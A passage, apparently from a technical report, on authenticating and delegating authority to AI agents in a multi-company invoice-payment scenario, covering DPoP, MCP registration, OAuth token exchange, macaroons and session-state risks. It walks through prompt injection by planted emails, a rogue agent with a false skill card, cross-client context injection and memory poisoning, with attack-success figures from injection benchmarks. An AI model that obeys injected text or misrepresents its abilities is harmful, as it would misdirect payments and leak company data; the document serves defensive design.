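DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, does a similar job inside the web request. The assistant creates a key pair, and the authorization server puts a hash of the public key in the token. The assistant sends the token and a freshly signed proof with every request. The proof contains the public key, the type of request, its destination address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token.

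The finance company checks the signature and confirms that the public key matches the hash in the token. It also checks that the request type, address and token hash are right, that the proof is recent, and that it hasn't seen the unique number before. The thief with the log file can't sign a new proof, and the company will reject any old proof in the log because of its time or unique number.

DPoP fits the third hop better if the finance company has a gateway, because mutual TLS ends there and the finance agent depends on the gateway to pass on the certificate's details. A DPoP proof travels with the request, so the finance agent can check it directly. But the proof doesn't cover the request body, so a hostile gateway could change the account number in the payment order without invalidating the proof.

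Fisher and Galluzzo recommend DPoP to protect against token theft, but the basic rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) require neither DPoP nor certificate-bound tokens. MCP clients send a bearer token in the request header, and they can send a certificate-bound token in the same header. DPoP uses its own header format, so the client and server would have to agree on it separately.

Neither method helps if the attacker controls the assistant, because the assistant signs whatever it sends. If an agent can run commands on its own machine, those commands may run under the same account and in the same container as the agent, so they could request the agent's identity from the SPIFFE helper. Keeping the key in a separate program that the model's tools can't reach reduces this risk.

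Prompt injection is harder to deal with because the attacker doesn't need a key. If a planted email causes the assistant to request a payment, the request still arrives with a valid certificate, a token tied to the right key and a valid proof. Otsuka and colleagues describe workload identity as authenticating "the container and not the content", and the same is true of every credential in the table, since each identifies a program but not the text steering it.

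### Client identity in MCP

At the second hop, the assistant is an MCP client and needs a client ID before it can ask the employee for access to the mailbox. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) ranks the ways to get one. The assistant uses its existing registration with the authorization server if it has one. Otherwise it uses a Client ID Metadata Document, if the server supports them, and then dynamic registration. As a last resort, it asks the user to type in the details.

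Dynamic registration lets any client register automatically and receive a new ID. This suited MCP, where an assistant often connects to servers its developers have never heard of, but the ID shows only that some program requested it. The July revision deprecates the method, and a future version will remove it, according to the project's announcement.

With a Client ID Metadata Document, the client's ID is a web address that its developer controls. That address hosts a short file with the client's name and the return addresses to which an authorization server may send login codes. Before asking the employee for consent, the authorization server fetches the file and checks that the ID in it exactly matches the address and that the file lists the return address in the login request. Under the Model Context Protocol proposal for this change, trust comes from the client's domain instead of prior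 registration. A mailbox server that handles company mail can therefore restrict access to clients from the employer's domain.

This works less well for desktop applications, which usually receive the login code at "localhost", meaning the user's own machine. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations*, a malicious program on that machine can give the genuine assistant's address as its ID and wait for the code on a local port. The authorization server then fetches the genuine assistant's file, and the employee sees that assistant's name. The rules require the server to display where the code will go, and recommend an extra warning for clients that only use localhost. That warning probably won't stop many attacks, since the genuine application would trigger it too.

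A smaller risk arises when the authorization server fetches the file, because an unknown client chooses the address. An attacker could supply the address of an administration page inside the company's network, so the server should refuse to fetch from internal addresses.

### Checking who issued the login code

An assistant that uses many tool servers also deals with many authorization servers, and an attacker may run one of them. This makes a mix-up attack possible:

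1. The assistant starts a login with the attacker's authorization server.
2. That server redirects the employee's browser to the honest authorization server, which protects the mailbox.
3. The employee sees a familiar page and approves. The honest server sends a login code back to the assistant.
4. The assistant still believes it is dealing with the attacker's server, so it sends the code there to exchange it for a token. It also sends the random value that normally makes an intercepted code useless.
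5. The attacker uses both at the honest server and gets access to the mailbox.

The July revision of the Model Context Protocol requires the assistant to check the issuer, which identifies the server that produced the code. Before opening the browser, the assistant records the issuer it expects. If the response includes an issuer, the assistant compares the two character by character, and if they differ, it must not send the code anywhere. In the attack above, the assistant would expect the attacker's issuer but receive the honest server's, so it would stop at step 4.

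The protection works only if the honest server includes its name in its response, which the rules recommend but don't require. If a server has announced that it includes its name and the name is missing, the assistant must reject the response. If the server has made no such announcement and sends no name, the assistant proceeds and the attack still works. The project expects to make the name mandatory in a later version. Until then, a reviewer should check whether the authorization servers in the chain send it.

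The same revision ties a client's stored credentials to the issuer that supplied them. If the mailbox server names a new authorization server, the assistant must not send its old credentials there. It has to register again, or show an error if someone registered it by hand. Without this rule, an attacker who took over the mailbox server could point the assistant at a fake authorization server and collect its secret. A client that uses a metadata document doesn't need to register again, because its ID is a public address.

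MCP messages also carry names for the client and the server, but these don't prove identity. The Model Context Protocol project's current draft describes the names as self-reported and unverified, intended for display, logging and debugging, and advises against using them for security decisions. A gateway rule that admits only clients named "Company Assistant" will admit any client that reports that name. For a remote tool server, the web address the assistant connected to is better evidence, since the server's TLS certificate confirms it.

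Tool servers that run on the user's own machine and communicate through standard input and output don't use the OAuth rules in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). They get their credentials from their environment instead. The assistant can identify such a server only by the command that started it. That command may run with all the user's privileges, so the MCP project's security guidance requires clients with one-click installation to show the user the whole command and get approval before running it.

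### When an old consent covers a new client

A mailbox server that fetches mail from a separate provider acts as a proxy, and it can let an attacker reuse the employee's consent even if every login is genuine. The project's guidance lists four conditions for this flaw: the proxy uses one fixed client ID with the provider; it lets MCP clients register dynamically; the provider leaves a cookie in the browser that records the user's consent; and the proxy doesn't ask the user to approve each new client before sending them on to the provider.

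Here is how the attack would reach the employee's mailbox:

1. The employee connects the assistant to the mailbox server in the normal way and approves access at the mail provider.
2. The provider stores a cookie in the employee's browser. It records consent for the mailbox server's fixed ID, because the provider has never heard of the assistant.
3. An attacker registers a new client with the mailbox server and gives a return address that the attacker controls.
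4. The attacker sends the employee a link that starts a login for this new client.
5. The employee clicks. The mailbox server forwards the browser to the provider under the same fixed ID as before.
6. The provider finds its cookie and skips the consent page.
7. The mailbox server issues a login code for the new client and sends it to the attacker's address.
8. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and reads the employee's mail.

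The provider behaved reasonably, since the employee had approved the mailbox server, but nobody asked the employee about the attacker's client. This is Hardy's confused deputy again, because the mailbox server acts for the attacker using access it got for the assistant.

To prevent this, the mailbox server must keep a list of the clients each user has approved and check it before step 5. If the client isn't on the list, the server shows its own consent page with the client's name, the access it requests and the address that will receive the authorization code. The employee would then see that an unfamiliar client is requesting permission to read company mail.

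A poorly built consent page is easy to bypass. Any cookie that records approval must name the specific client, or approval of one client will again count for others. The return address must match the registered one exactly. The server must also wait until the user approves before creating the random value that ties the start of a login to its end. Otherwise, an attacker can build a link that skips the consent page.

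Deprecating dynamic registration doesn't remove the flaw from proxies that still support it. Metadata documents may not remove it either, since an attacker can publish one too. A proxy that accepts unknown clients should ask the user to consent to each one, however the client got its ID.

### Signed cards and unproven skills

When the assistant chooses a finance agent, it has to judge a claim about the agent's abilities as well as its identity. The operator of an A2A agent writes the list of skills on the agent's card. Lotfi and colleagues found that every field describing a skill is self-asserted and that the protocol has no way to verify any of them.

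They describe a rogue agent that follows every protocol rule. In the invoice example, its card might advertise supplier payments with fraud screening. The assistant reads the card, picks the agent, and sends it the invoice and the company's bank details. The agent keeps the details, pays nobody, and returns a convincing receipt.

A signature on the card wouldn't prove that the agent has the skills it claims, because the rogue operator can sign a false card with a real key. The signature shows only that the operator made the claim and that nobody changed it on the way. Signing is still worth requiring, because it stops anyone else from altering an honest company's card undetected.

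Third-party attestation would add a statement from someone other than the operator. A testing company might examine the finance agent and sign a record of which skills it tested, when, and for how long the result is valid. The record would have to identify the agent's public key, or a rogue agent could attach an honest agent's record to its own card. The assistant would check the tester's signature and confirm that the agent holds the matching private key and that nobody has withdrawn the result.

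This would make false claims harder, though how much harder depends on how good the tester is and who pays for the test. The results also go out of date quickly, because the operator can change the model or its instructions the day after the test. A record that the finance company holds a payment licence would probably stay accurate longer than a test of its agent, because it concerns a legal entity that regulators can punish.

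If an employer has one finance partner, it is simpler for people to choose the partner, sign a contract, and fix the partner's address and signing key in the assistant's configuration. The language model then never has to choose a payment company based on the company's advertisement.

### NIST's work on agent identity

The US government has started to collect these pieces into practical advice. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposed project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which would build example systems in its laboratories from commercial products and publish a guide to how it built them.

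The February paper covers identifying agents, authorizing them, linking them to the users they act for, logging what they do, and tracking the data that influences them. It mostly asks questions, including whether an agent's identity should last for one task or stay fixed, and whether it should depend on particular hardware. It also asks what counts as strong authentication for an agent, and how a company should issue, update and revoke the agent's keys. The standards under consideration include MCP, OAuth and SPIFFE, but not A2A.

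The paper limits the first phase to agents inside enterprises, where a company can see and control both the agents and the systems they use, and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources. That is a reasonable place to begin, but the guide may therefore help more with the assistant and its mailbox than with a finance agent at another company.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the description of a conference session on 10 November that still called the project "planned". NIST has published several related pieces in the meantime:

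- In August, Fisher and Galluzzo's post drew on the responses. They argued that each agent needs its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it, and warned against giving agents people's logins.
- In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. Jadhav (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, reports that they cover how agencies and cloud providers issue, verify and revoke tokens. They apply to tokens generally, not only to those that agents hold.
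- In October, Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, continued the series with principles for designing these systems.
- The centre has also released a summary of the comments on the concept paper. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's web page, invites further comments on a rolling basis. (The page now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the paper had "AI".)

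Fisher and Galluzzo, of NIST, believe that existing identity standards are the right foundation for agents, and that most of the current trouble comes from companies ignoring them. Otsuka and colleagues argue instead that agents differ so much from people that their identity systems must be designed from first principles. On the question of which program is calling, Fisher and Galluzzo's position looks stronger. SPIFFE, mutual TLS and DPoP can already establish this, all three work without a human at the keyboard, and Otsuka and colleagues rate SPIFFE as ready for production. Their case is much stronger when the finance company knows it is talking to the assistant but still needs to establish which employee the assistant is acting for.

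## Passing the user's authority down the chain

Designers have four main ways to carry the employee's authority to the finance company and the bank. The assistant can forward the employee's own token, or use its own broad account for everyone's requests. It can trade the token for a new one at each hop. Or it can use a capability token, whose permissions any holder can narrow before passing it on.

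A good method should narrow authority at each hop (attenuation), so that no later party holds more than an earlier one gave. South's white paper for the OpenID Foundation adds that the bank at the end of the chain should be able to verify both the agent that called it and the whole path back to the employee.

### Forwarding the token or using a broad account

Forwarding the token takes the least work. The assistant sends its token to the mailbox server, which sends the same token to the mail provider. MCP forbids this practice, known as token passthrough, so the mailbox server needs a separate token for the provider.

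If the mail provider accepted tokens meant for the mailbox server, a thief who broke into that server could use every token it had received to call the provider directly. The assistant could also call the provider directly, skipping any filters or rate limits that the mailbox server applies. The provider's log would be misleading too, because calls from the mailbox server would look like calls from the assistant. Otsuka and colleagues argue that replaying a user's token in this way destroys the accountability that made OAuth valuable.

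Forwarding the token is defensible inside a single application but not between the assistant and an outside finance company. Inside a single application, one team runs both programs, the token lists both as its audience, and both apply the same limits.

With a broad account, the assistant logs in to the finance company as itself and requests payments for anyone who asks. The finance company learns no more about the employee than it did from the shared API key, and the account needs permission to request every payment that any employee might legitimately want. An intern with no authority to approve payments can then have the assistant request one, which makes the assistant a confused deputy.

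A broad account makes sense if the agent works for the organisation rather than for one person. An example is a nightly job that looks for unpaid invoices, though it should have permission only to read them.

### Exchanging the token at each hop

Token exchange gives each recipient a fresh token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines the method and is published as internet standard RFC 8693.

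Before contacting the finance agent, the assistant sends the authorization server a subject token, which identifies the employee, and an actor token, which identifies the assistant. It also specifies the service it needs to call and the scope it needs. The server checks both tokens and decides whether this assistant may act for this employee. If so, it issues a new token. To help the server decide, the employee's token may contain a "may_act" field that names who is allowed to act for the employee.

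Here is how the exchanges could work for the invoice if every company trusted one authorization server. The scopes and lifetimes are illustrative.

| Token for | Subject | Current actor | Earlier actor | Audience | Scope | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's request | Employee | None | None | Assistant | Handle invoices | 60 minutes |
| Mailbox search | Employee | Assistant | None | Mailbox tool server | Read mail | 5 minutes |
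| Payment task | Employee | Assistant | None | Finance agent | Request a supplier payment | 5 minutes |
| Payment order | Employee | Finance agent | Assistant | Bank's payment tool | Create a payment | 1 minute |

The employee stays the subject throughout, so the bank can log whom the payment was for. When the finance agent makes its own exchange, it becomes the current actor, and the server moves the assistant into a nested record of earlier actors. Each token works at only one service, so someone who steals the finance agent's token can't use it to read the employee's mail.

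RFC 8693 permits this careful setup but doesn't guarantee it. The audience, scope and actor token are optional in a request. One of the standard's examples treats a request without an actor token as impersonation, so a designer who wants both names in the bank's log should include an actor token. The new token may have a narrower scope than the old one, but whoever runs the authorization server has to write the rule that narrows it.

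The assistant can also easily request too much access at once. If it requests a single token for both the mailbox server and the finance agent, with permission to read and to pay, it is asking for both permissions at both services. Jones and colleagues advise clients to be careful with such requests. They also warn that if a server doesn't authenticate the programs requesting exchanges, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others.

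Under RFC 8693, when the bank decides whether to allow a payment, it may consider only the token's main fields and the current actor. The nested record of earlier actors is informational. Suppose the bank hears that attackers have taken over the employer's assistant, and then receives a token that lists the assistant as an earlier actor. Under the standard, the bank shouldn't refuse the payment for that reason. The authorization server should have refused the finance agent's exchange, or somebody should have revoked the token.

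This division of labour is reasonable, since a bank can't know the reputation of every agent at every customer. But it means a designer who lists the whole chain in a token can't assume the last service will check it. The list is mainly useful for investigating a bad payment afterwards.

Token exchange is a sensible default for the invoice. South's white paper recommends it for centrally managed systems because the authorization server controls policy in one place and can cancel access more easily. But each hop requires an extra request to the server, which hardly matters for one payment but could matter for an agent that starts hundreds of sub-agents to search files.

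### Tokens that any holder can narrow

Capability tokens, which build on the capabilities that Hardy proposed, avoid the extra trip. The best-known format is the macaroon, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014. It consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions and a signature.

Suppose the bank issues a macaroon for payments from the employer's account. The bank has a secret key, K, which it never shares. It computes the first signature with a keyed hash (HMAC), a short fingerprint of a message that nobody can compute without the key:

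s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

The employer wants to limit payments to one supplier. It adds that restriction and uses the current signature as the key for the next one:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "payee is this supplier's account")

The employer gives the assistant the identifier, the restriction and s₁, but keeps s₀. The assistant then adds a limit for this invoice:

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "amount is at most €4,200")

The finance agent receives the identifier, both restrictions and s₂, and sends them to the bank with its payment order. The bank repeats the calculation, starting from K, and checks that the result is s₂. Then it checks the payment against each restriction.

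The finance agent can add a third restriction, because s₂ is the only key it needs. To remove the €4,200 limit, it would have to present s₁, which it has never seen and can't work out from s₂. If it deletes the limit and keeps s₂, the bank's calculation ends at s₁ and the signatures don't match. Changing €4,200 to €42,000 fails for the same reason.

The assistant does have s₁, though, so an attacker who controls the assistant isn't bound by the €4,200 limit. The finance agent could also pay €4,200 ten times unless the bank keeps a record of used macaroons. And a plain macaroon is a bearer token, so anyone who steals a copy can use it.

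Macaroons are also weak evidence of who made a request, because their signatures don't identify who added each restriction. In the invoice example, the bank could verify that the authority came from the employer, but not that this employee wanted the payment. Dantuluri and Sundi credit macaroons with tracing authority back to a person's grant, which is fair if the bank issued the first macaroon to a known person.

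Checking a macaroon requires K, so the bank must check its own macaroons or share K. Biscuit, a newer format, uses public-key signatures instead. Each holder receives a one-time private key and uses it to sign any restrictions it adds, along with a new public key for the next holder. Any service with the issuer's public key can then check the whole token.

These formats are most useful for handing work to many sub-agents within one company. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) hosts several drafts that combine them with OAuth or specify where each should be used. *Identity Continuation Assertion* (2026) allows narrowing within one domain without contacting a server, but calls for a new grant whenever a request crosses into another domain. *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Liu and Li, 2026) lets an OAuth client narrow its own token for another application. In a later version of the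 draft, the client signs a restricted token that works only with the next party's key. The service checks the chain of tokens, every restriction, and proof that the sender holds the last key, so a stolen token is useless without that key.

### Crossing from one company to another

The token-exchange example assumed that three companies trusted one authorization server, which is unlikely. Identity chaining is a proposal for linking their separate servers:

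1. The assistant asks the employer's authorization server for a grant addressed to the finance company's authorization server.
2. The employer's server checks the employee's token and the assistant's identity, then signs the grant.
3. The assistant presents the grant to the finance company's server.
4. That server checks the signature, applies its own rules, and issues an access token for the finance agent.

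The finance company has to trust the employer's signing key, and the companies have to agree on what the names and scopes in the grant mean, but the finance company never has to accept the employer's access tokens directly. Servers may add, change or remove fields at the boundary between the companies, and identity chaining doesn't define how to represent those changes.

Schwenkschuster, Kasselmann and colleagues (2023) published the first version, *Identity Chaining across Trust Domains*, as a work item of the IETF's OAuth working group. By June 2026, *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining* (Schwenkschuster, 2026) had reached version 14 but was still a draft. Drafts are valid for no more than six months, and that version was valid until 4 December.

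Transaction tokens are for requests inside the finance company, where several internal programs may handle a request before it reaches the bank. A transaction token is a short-lived signed record of who started a request and what it concerns. The internal programs pass it along unchanged, so none of them can quietly substitute another employee, and it isn't meant to leave the company. Transaction tokens were apparently still a draft in April, because *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) gives standard numbers for related token types but none for this one. McGuinness complains that no consistent rule exists for describing an actor across grants, access tokens and transaction tokens. The assistant's identity could therefore change form or disappear as the request moves between them.

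*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tries to fix two weaknesses in RFC 8693's list of actors. The authorization server writes that list alone, without proof that each agent agreed to delegate, and the list doesn't show what limits applied at each hop. The draft proposes a separate record for every delegation, containing the two agents' identities, the time, and optionally the scope and a detailed policy. The authorization server must sign each record, and the delegating agent should sign it too. Each hop must keep or narrow the scope.

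They also want the authorization server to consider asking the user again before a delegation. It should normally ask if the receiving agent is new to the user, the operation is risky, or the request enters another domain. The first request to pay through the finance agent would meet all three conditions, so the employee would see a page naming the finance agent and describing the payment. That page would be much better evidence than the anonymous approval requests that Lotfi and colleagues found in A2A.

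Under the draft, the bank can also use the history to refuse a request, because the whole chain becomes invalid if an administrator has revoked any agent in it. Signed delegation records could support this kind of refusal, but RFC 8693's nested actors can't.

Long chains can take up much of the space available for a request's headers. Each record adds roughly 500 to 1,000 bytes, so five hops could add as much as 5 KB, and many web proxies limit a request's headers to 8 KB in total. Liu and colleagues recommend at most five hops, and suggest storing long chains on the server and sending only a reference.

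A harder problem is who vouches for older records after they cross a boundary. In one part of the draft, services check each record with the key of the server that issued it. In another, the receiving company's server signs the older records again, so that its key verifies them all. Under the second arrangement, the bank would have to trust the finance company about what the employer approved, unless the assistant's own signature is also present. The draft should settle this, because it is the most important case for a chain that includes a compromised company.

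The proposal is at an early stage. Its first version, from June 2026, is an individual submission by people at Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, and expires on 8 December. A company building the invoice system now should use token exchange and a contract with its finance partner, and may be able to add the delegation records later.

### An authority envelope for the whole session

Even narrow tokens can be dangerous in combination. An agent allowed to read confidential files and send outside email can leak the files without exceeding either permission. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) addresses this with a signed envelope that covers a whole session. A gateway between the agents and their tools holds the envelope, so the language model can't edit it.

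The envelope contains the scope, the chain of principals with a budget, a history of actions so far, and a statement of what the user wants done. The scope has four parts: permitted resources (R), permitted types of action (A), permitted classes of data (D), and forbidden combinations of actions (X). When one agent delegates to another, the gateway combines the first agent's scope with the scope for the second agent's role:

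S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

A permission carries over only if both scopes contain it, while prohibitions accumulate. The budget limits, for example, the number of irreversible actions and the depth of delegation. What a parent has used also counts against its sub-agent's budget, so agents can't get a fresh budget by delegating. Muruaga proves from these rules that the set of resources within an agent's reach never grows at a hop. It can stay the same if nobody gives the sub-agents narrower roles.

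Before each action, the gateway checks the agent's identity, the scope, the history and the remaining budget. It also checks that the request belongs to this session, that the action fits the stated task, and that the audit log is working. High-impact actions need a single-use approval tied to the exact action.

Muruaga tested the envelope on InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 prompt injection cases, and AgentDojo, in which agents do office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. For AgentDojo, Muruaga assumed the model would always obey the injected instructions, and inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one.

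| Type of attack | Succeeded without the envelope | Succeeded with it |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent: stealing data | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent: direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| AgentDojo: sending money to the attacker | 75% | 0% |
| AgentDojo: deleting things | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo: altering records or plans | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The agent completed the user's task less often with the protection in place. Across AgentDojo, the completion rate fell by 8.6 percentage points when the test simulated human approvals, and by 13.9 points when the gateway refused everything that needed approval. The drop was larger in banking, where the rate fell from 68.8% to 58.8% with simulated approvals and to 50.0% with refusals. The checks took 0.24 milliseconds at the 99th percentile on an otherwise idle laptop-class machine.

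The 0% results depend heavily on a complete list of forbidden combinations. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list for InjecAgent, data theft rose from 0% to 39.9%. Most of the remaining direct-harm attacks need only one permitted action, so a rule about combinations can't catch them.

Paying the invoice requires the agent to read an untrusted email and then send money, a combination a security team would forbid. The envelope lets the stated task override a forbidden pair if someone sets this before the session starts, but the override removes the rule that would have stopped a payment steered by a malicious email. The gateway would still catch a changed account number if the stated task limited payments to the supplier's known account, or if a person had to approve the exact payment. It wouldn't catch the change if it only checked that "read mail" and "make payment" were permitted actions.

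Muruaga also compared the envelope with Progent, a system that applies rules to an agent's tool calls. Both reduced AgentDojo attacks to zero with similar task completion, so the test gives little reason to prefer the envelope for a single agent. Its advantage should appear in long delegation chains. The evidence for those chains comes from 99 scenarios with two to eight hops. All produced the expected result, but Muruaga designed the scenarios.

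All the benchmarks are synthetic. Attacks that span two sessions also get through, because the envelope's history resets with each session. An agent could read a file in one session and send it in the next.

### The broker experiment

Dantuluri and Sundi's broker uses many of the same parts. Each agent has a workload identity, and at every delegation the broker issues a narrower, short-lived token that works only for the agent that receives it. The broker then checks every tool call outside the model.

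They simulated 2,000 delegation scenarios in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could perform all 8,100 with a shared bearer token, but an average of 1.5 with the broker. The broker also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens, withstood 11 planned attacks on its design, and took about 2.6 microseconds per decision.

The broker's developers evaluated it themselves in a synthetic experiment and didn't test it with a live language model. They haven't released the code, which is about 160 lines of Python.

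Some of the numbers are less impressive than they look. The average of 1.5 is just the average task size in the simulation, since the broker grants each sub-agent exactly the actions in its task. Dantuluri and Sundi put more weight on their finding that the compromised agent's reach doesn't grow as the company adds tools. Random guesses at a keyed hash practically never succeed, so the forgery test mainly rules out a serious programming mistake. The 2.6 microseconds were measured on a laptop and don't include a network trip to a broker elsewhere.

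The experiment indicates that checking a narrow token takes almost no computing time. Most of the effort lies in writing the right restriction for each task, and the simulation supplied those restrictions automatically. One test also confirmed that a stolen token works if the attacker can present the victim's workload identity, so the broker is no more secure than the system that issues those identities.

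### Cancelling authority during a task

Suppose the employee notices a wrong account number two minutes after asking for the payment and cancels it. The finance agent may already have a token. Under RFC 8693, an exchange doesn't create a lasting link between the old token and the new one, so revoking the employee's token doesn't automatically revoke the finance agent's. An authorization server can track which tokens were issued from which, but its developers have to build that.

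Expiry limits the damage, but token lifetimes can add up. For example, the assistant might get a 15-minute token for the finance agent just before the employee cancels. Near the end of those 15 minutes, the finance agent could trade it for a 15-minute token for a settlement agent, which could later trade that for a 15-minute token at the bank. The payment could then go through almost 45 minutes after the cancellation. If no server lets a new token outlast the one traded for it, all three tokens expire within the original 15 minutes. RFC 8693 allows this rule but doesn't require it.

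Liu and colleagues recommend lifetimes of 5 to 15 minutes for delegated tokens. In their draft, revoking the employee's original grant invalidates every token derived from it, and services must verify that the grant is still valid. They concede that checking every hop may be impractical across companies or under heavy traffic. In those cases, services may have to depend on short lifetimes and revocation notices.

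Macaroons and similar tokens are harder to revoke because an agent can pass on a copy with narrower permissions without telling any server. South's white paper calls revocation a largely unsolved problem in these systems. It points to the Shared Signals Framework, an OpenID Foundation standard that lets services notify one another about security events. It also suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a credential, because time limits don't suit software that can make thousands of calls a minute.

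A use limit works well for the invoice because the bank can accept a token for one payment and refuse it afterwards. The bank should also check that the token hasn't been revoked immediately before it moves the money, because revoking the token later won't bring the money back.

Sub-agents can outlive the agent that started them. If the assistant starts three sub-agents to match invoices with orders and then crashes, the sub-agents' tokens remain valid. They may continue working even though nobody is reading their results or can correct them.

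Deliberately stopping the supervisor may not stop the agents below it. In Liu and colleagues' draft, revoking an agent's own token affects only that token. To stop the agents below the supervisor, an administrator has to revoke the delegation itself or the supervisor's identity, neither of which happens when the supervisor crashes.

One remedy is to give each sub-agent a lease on its authority that expires after a few minutes unless a working supervisor, or a person who has taken over, renews it. If the supervisor disappears and nobody takes over, the sub-agents soon lose their authority. A brief network failure may also prevent renewal and interrupt useful work, so long jobs need a safe way to pause and resume.

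A company that permanently retires an agent needs to do more than revoke its credentials. South's white paper warns that the agent may still have registrations and trust relationships at other services, and attackers can use these orphaned privileges to gain access. It recommends deleting the agent's identity, telling every connected service to remove it from access lists, and transferring or shutting down whatever the agent owned.

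The employer can do this only for its own agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, point out that an organisation loses direct control over the whole system once other organisations' agents take part. The employer can't shut down the finance company's settlement agent, so the two companies need to agree beforehand on how to send a cancellation, how quickly agents must obey it, and who is responsible if a payment goes out anyway.

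### Extending OAuth or starting again

*AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) argues for extending OAuth rather than building a new system for agents. In this proposal, the employee signs in through OpenID Connect, the login standard built on OAuth, and registers the assistant with the same identity provider. The employee then issues a delegation token that authorizes the assistant to do certain tasks. Another company can check the employee's identity, the assistant's identity and the delegation through that provider.

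Their main argument is that websites and companies already run these protocols and have learned from years of mistakes with them. They think giving an agent access needn't differ much from letting an application read your calendar, though agents require more care. South's white paper takes the same position and warns that separate systems from different vendors would leave agents with many incompatible identities. South led both projects, so they shouldn't count as independent endorsements.

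Otsuka and colleagues want designers to start afresh from the ways agents differ from humans, instead of treating those differences as exceptions to a system for humans. They argue that agents break OAuth's assumption that a person will be present to consent to one application's access. They add that agents have no legal standing of their own, so an agent's identity always depends on a person or organisation behind it.

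Their best evidence is that no production-ready standard exists for chains of delegation. Services also lack a shared vocabulary for comparing permissions. If the finance company has a permission called "settle invoices" and the bank has one called "create payments", neither company's software can automatically determine whether the second is narrower than the first.

The two sides agree about much of this, since South's white paper also raises doubts about OAuth across company boundaries. Dantuluri and Sundi found that the parts are mature, but that no standard combines them for delegation between agents. The two sides mainly disagree about whether these gaps justify new foundations.

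Extending OAuth looks like a better way to record who gave authority to whom than building a new identity system. With a new system, the finance company and the bank would still have to agree on what "settle invoices" means, and they would also have to be willing to replace systems that work. A new kind of credential also would not make a language model predictable.

Otsuka and colleagues' argument is stronger when it concerns what the employee meant. South, Marro and colleagues propose translating permissions in ordinary language into precise rules, and the white paper suggests using AI to help. If that translation turns "pay this invoice" into permission to pay the account in a forged email, the money will go to the wrong person even if every later token is valid, narrow and correctly signed.

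## Keeping session state verified between steps

Access tokens often expire within minutes, and a careful service checks them on every request. The records agents keep between steps usually last longer and are checked much less. The finance agent may act on a stored "approved" the next day without checking who approved what.

### What a pipeline remembers

A reviewer can list these records in the same way as the hops, asking who created each one, who can read or change it, and when anyone last checked it. For the invoice, the answers might look like this:

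| Stored item | Who created it | Who can read or change it | Last check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context identifier for the conversation with the finance agent | The assistant or the finance agent | Any client that presents it, unless the finance agent checks ownership | Often never |
| Task record, such as "pay €4,200, waiting" | The finance agent | The finance agent, and perhaps anyone with the task number | When the task last changed state |
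| Conversation history | The employee, the assistant, and everyone whose emails it read | The assistant, and anyone whose text reaches it | Never as a whole |
| Memory, meaning notes the assistant keeps for later jobs | The assistant's model | Anyone whose text leads the model to save a note | Possibly months ago |
| Cached tool descriptions | The tool server's operator | The operator, at any time | When the assistant last fetched them |
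| Earlier approvals | The employee | Whichever program stored them | When the employee clicked |

The conversation history and the memory are the least reliable parts of the session state, because they mix text from people with very different authority. Suppose the assistant reads a forged email and saves the account number in it as "supplier's bank details". Next month it uses the saved number to make a payment, and nothing in the note shows that the number came from an email. The assistant should save the source with each note and still look up the account in the company's supplier records before any payment.

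Cached tool descriptions matter because the model uses them to decide what a tool does. Since July, the Model Context Protocol has required every tool list to include a freshness period and a marker showing whether shared caches may store it. Nwodo and Garg (2026), in *Governance as Infrastructure*, warn that if the list varies with each user's permissions, the wrong marker can leak one customer's list to another.

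### Entering another client's conversation

In A2A, a context identifier groups related tasks into one conversation, so the finance agent can use what it learned from earlier tasks. A task belongs to the client that created it, but Lotfi and colleagues found that the specification doesn't require a server to record who created a context or to check who joins it.

In their attack, which they call cross-client context injection, the intruder is a legitimate client with a valid login. In the invoice example, it could be another customer of the finance company:

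1. The employer's assistant starts a conversation with the finance agent under context identifier X. Over several weeks, the conversation fills up with suppliers, account numbers and approvals.
2. The attacker gets hold of X, perhaps from a log file, and logs in to the finance company under its own name.
3. The attacker sends a message with X as its context and no task number. A2A permits this as a way to start a new task in an existing conversation.
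4. The finance agent checks only that the context and task identifiers match. The message has no task number to conflict with X, so it passes.
5. The finance agent creates the task and answers it using the employer's history.

The attacker can now learn about the employer's business, for example by asking which suppliers are due for payment and getting an answer from the employer's records. The attacker's messages also stay in the history, where the finance agent will read them the next time the employer's assistant asks for something. A line such as "this supplier has moved to a new bank" could redirect the €4,200.

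Lotfi and colleagues propose that the server tie each context identifier to the authenticated client that created it. Before accessing the stored history, the server would reject messages from anyone except the owner and participants the owner has authorized. The rule passed the same kind of formal check as their fix for anonymous approval requests.

The attacker needs a valid identifier, which is hard to guess if it is long and random. But A2A lets servers accept identifiers that clients make up, and identifiers tend to end up in logs. An ownership check takes about one database lookup, so there is little reason to rely on identifiers staying secret instead.

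The check can't distinguish between agents that share an identity. If all the employer's agents use one API key, the finance company will record the same owner for every conversation they start, and an assistant in the marketing department could join the conversation about payments. With exchanged tokens, the finance agent can record both the assistant and the employee as the owner, and check for both.

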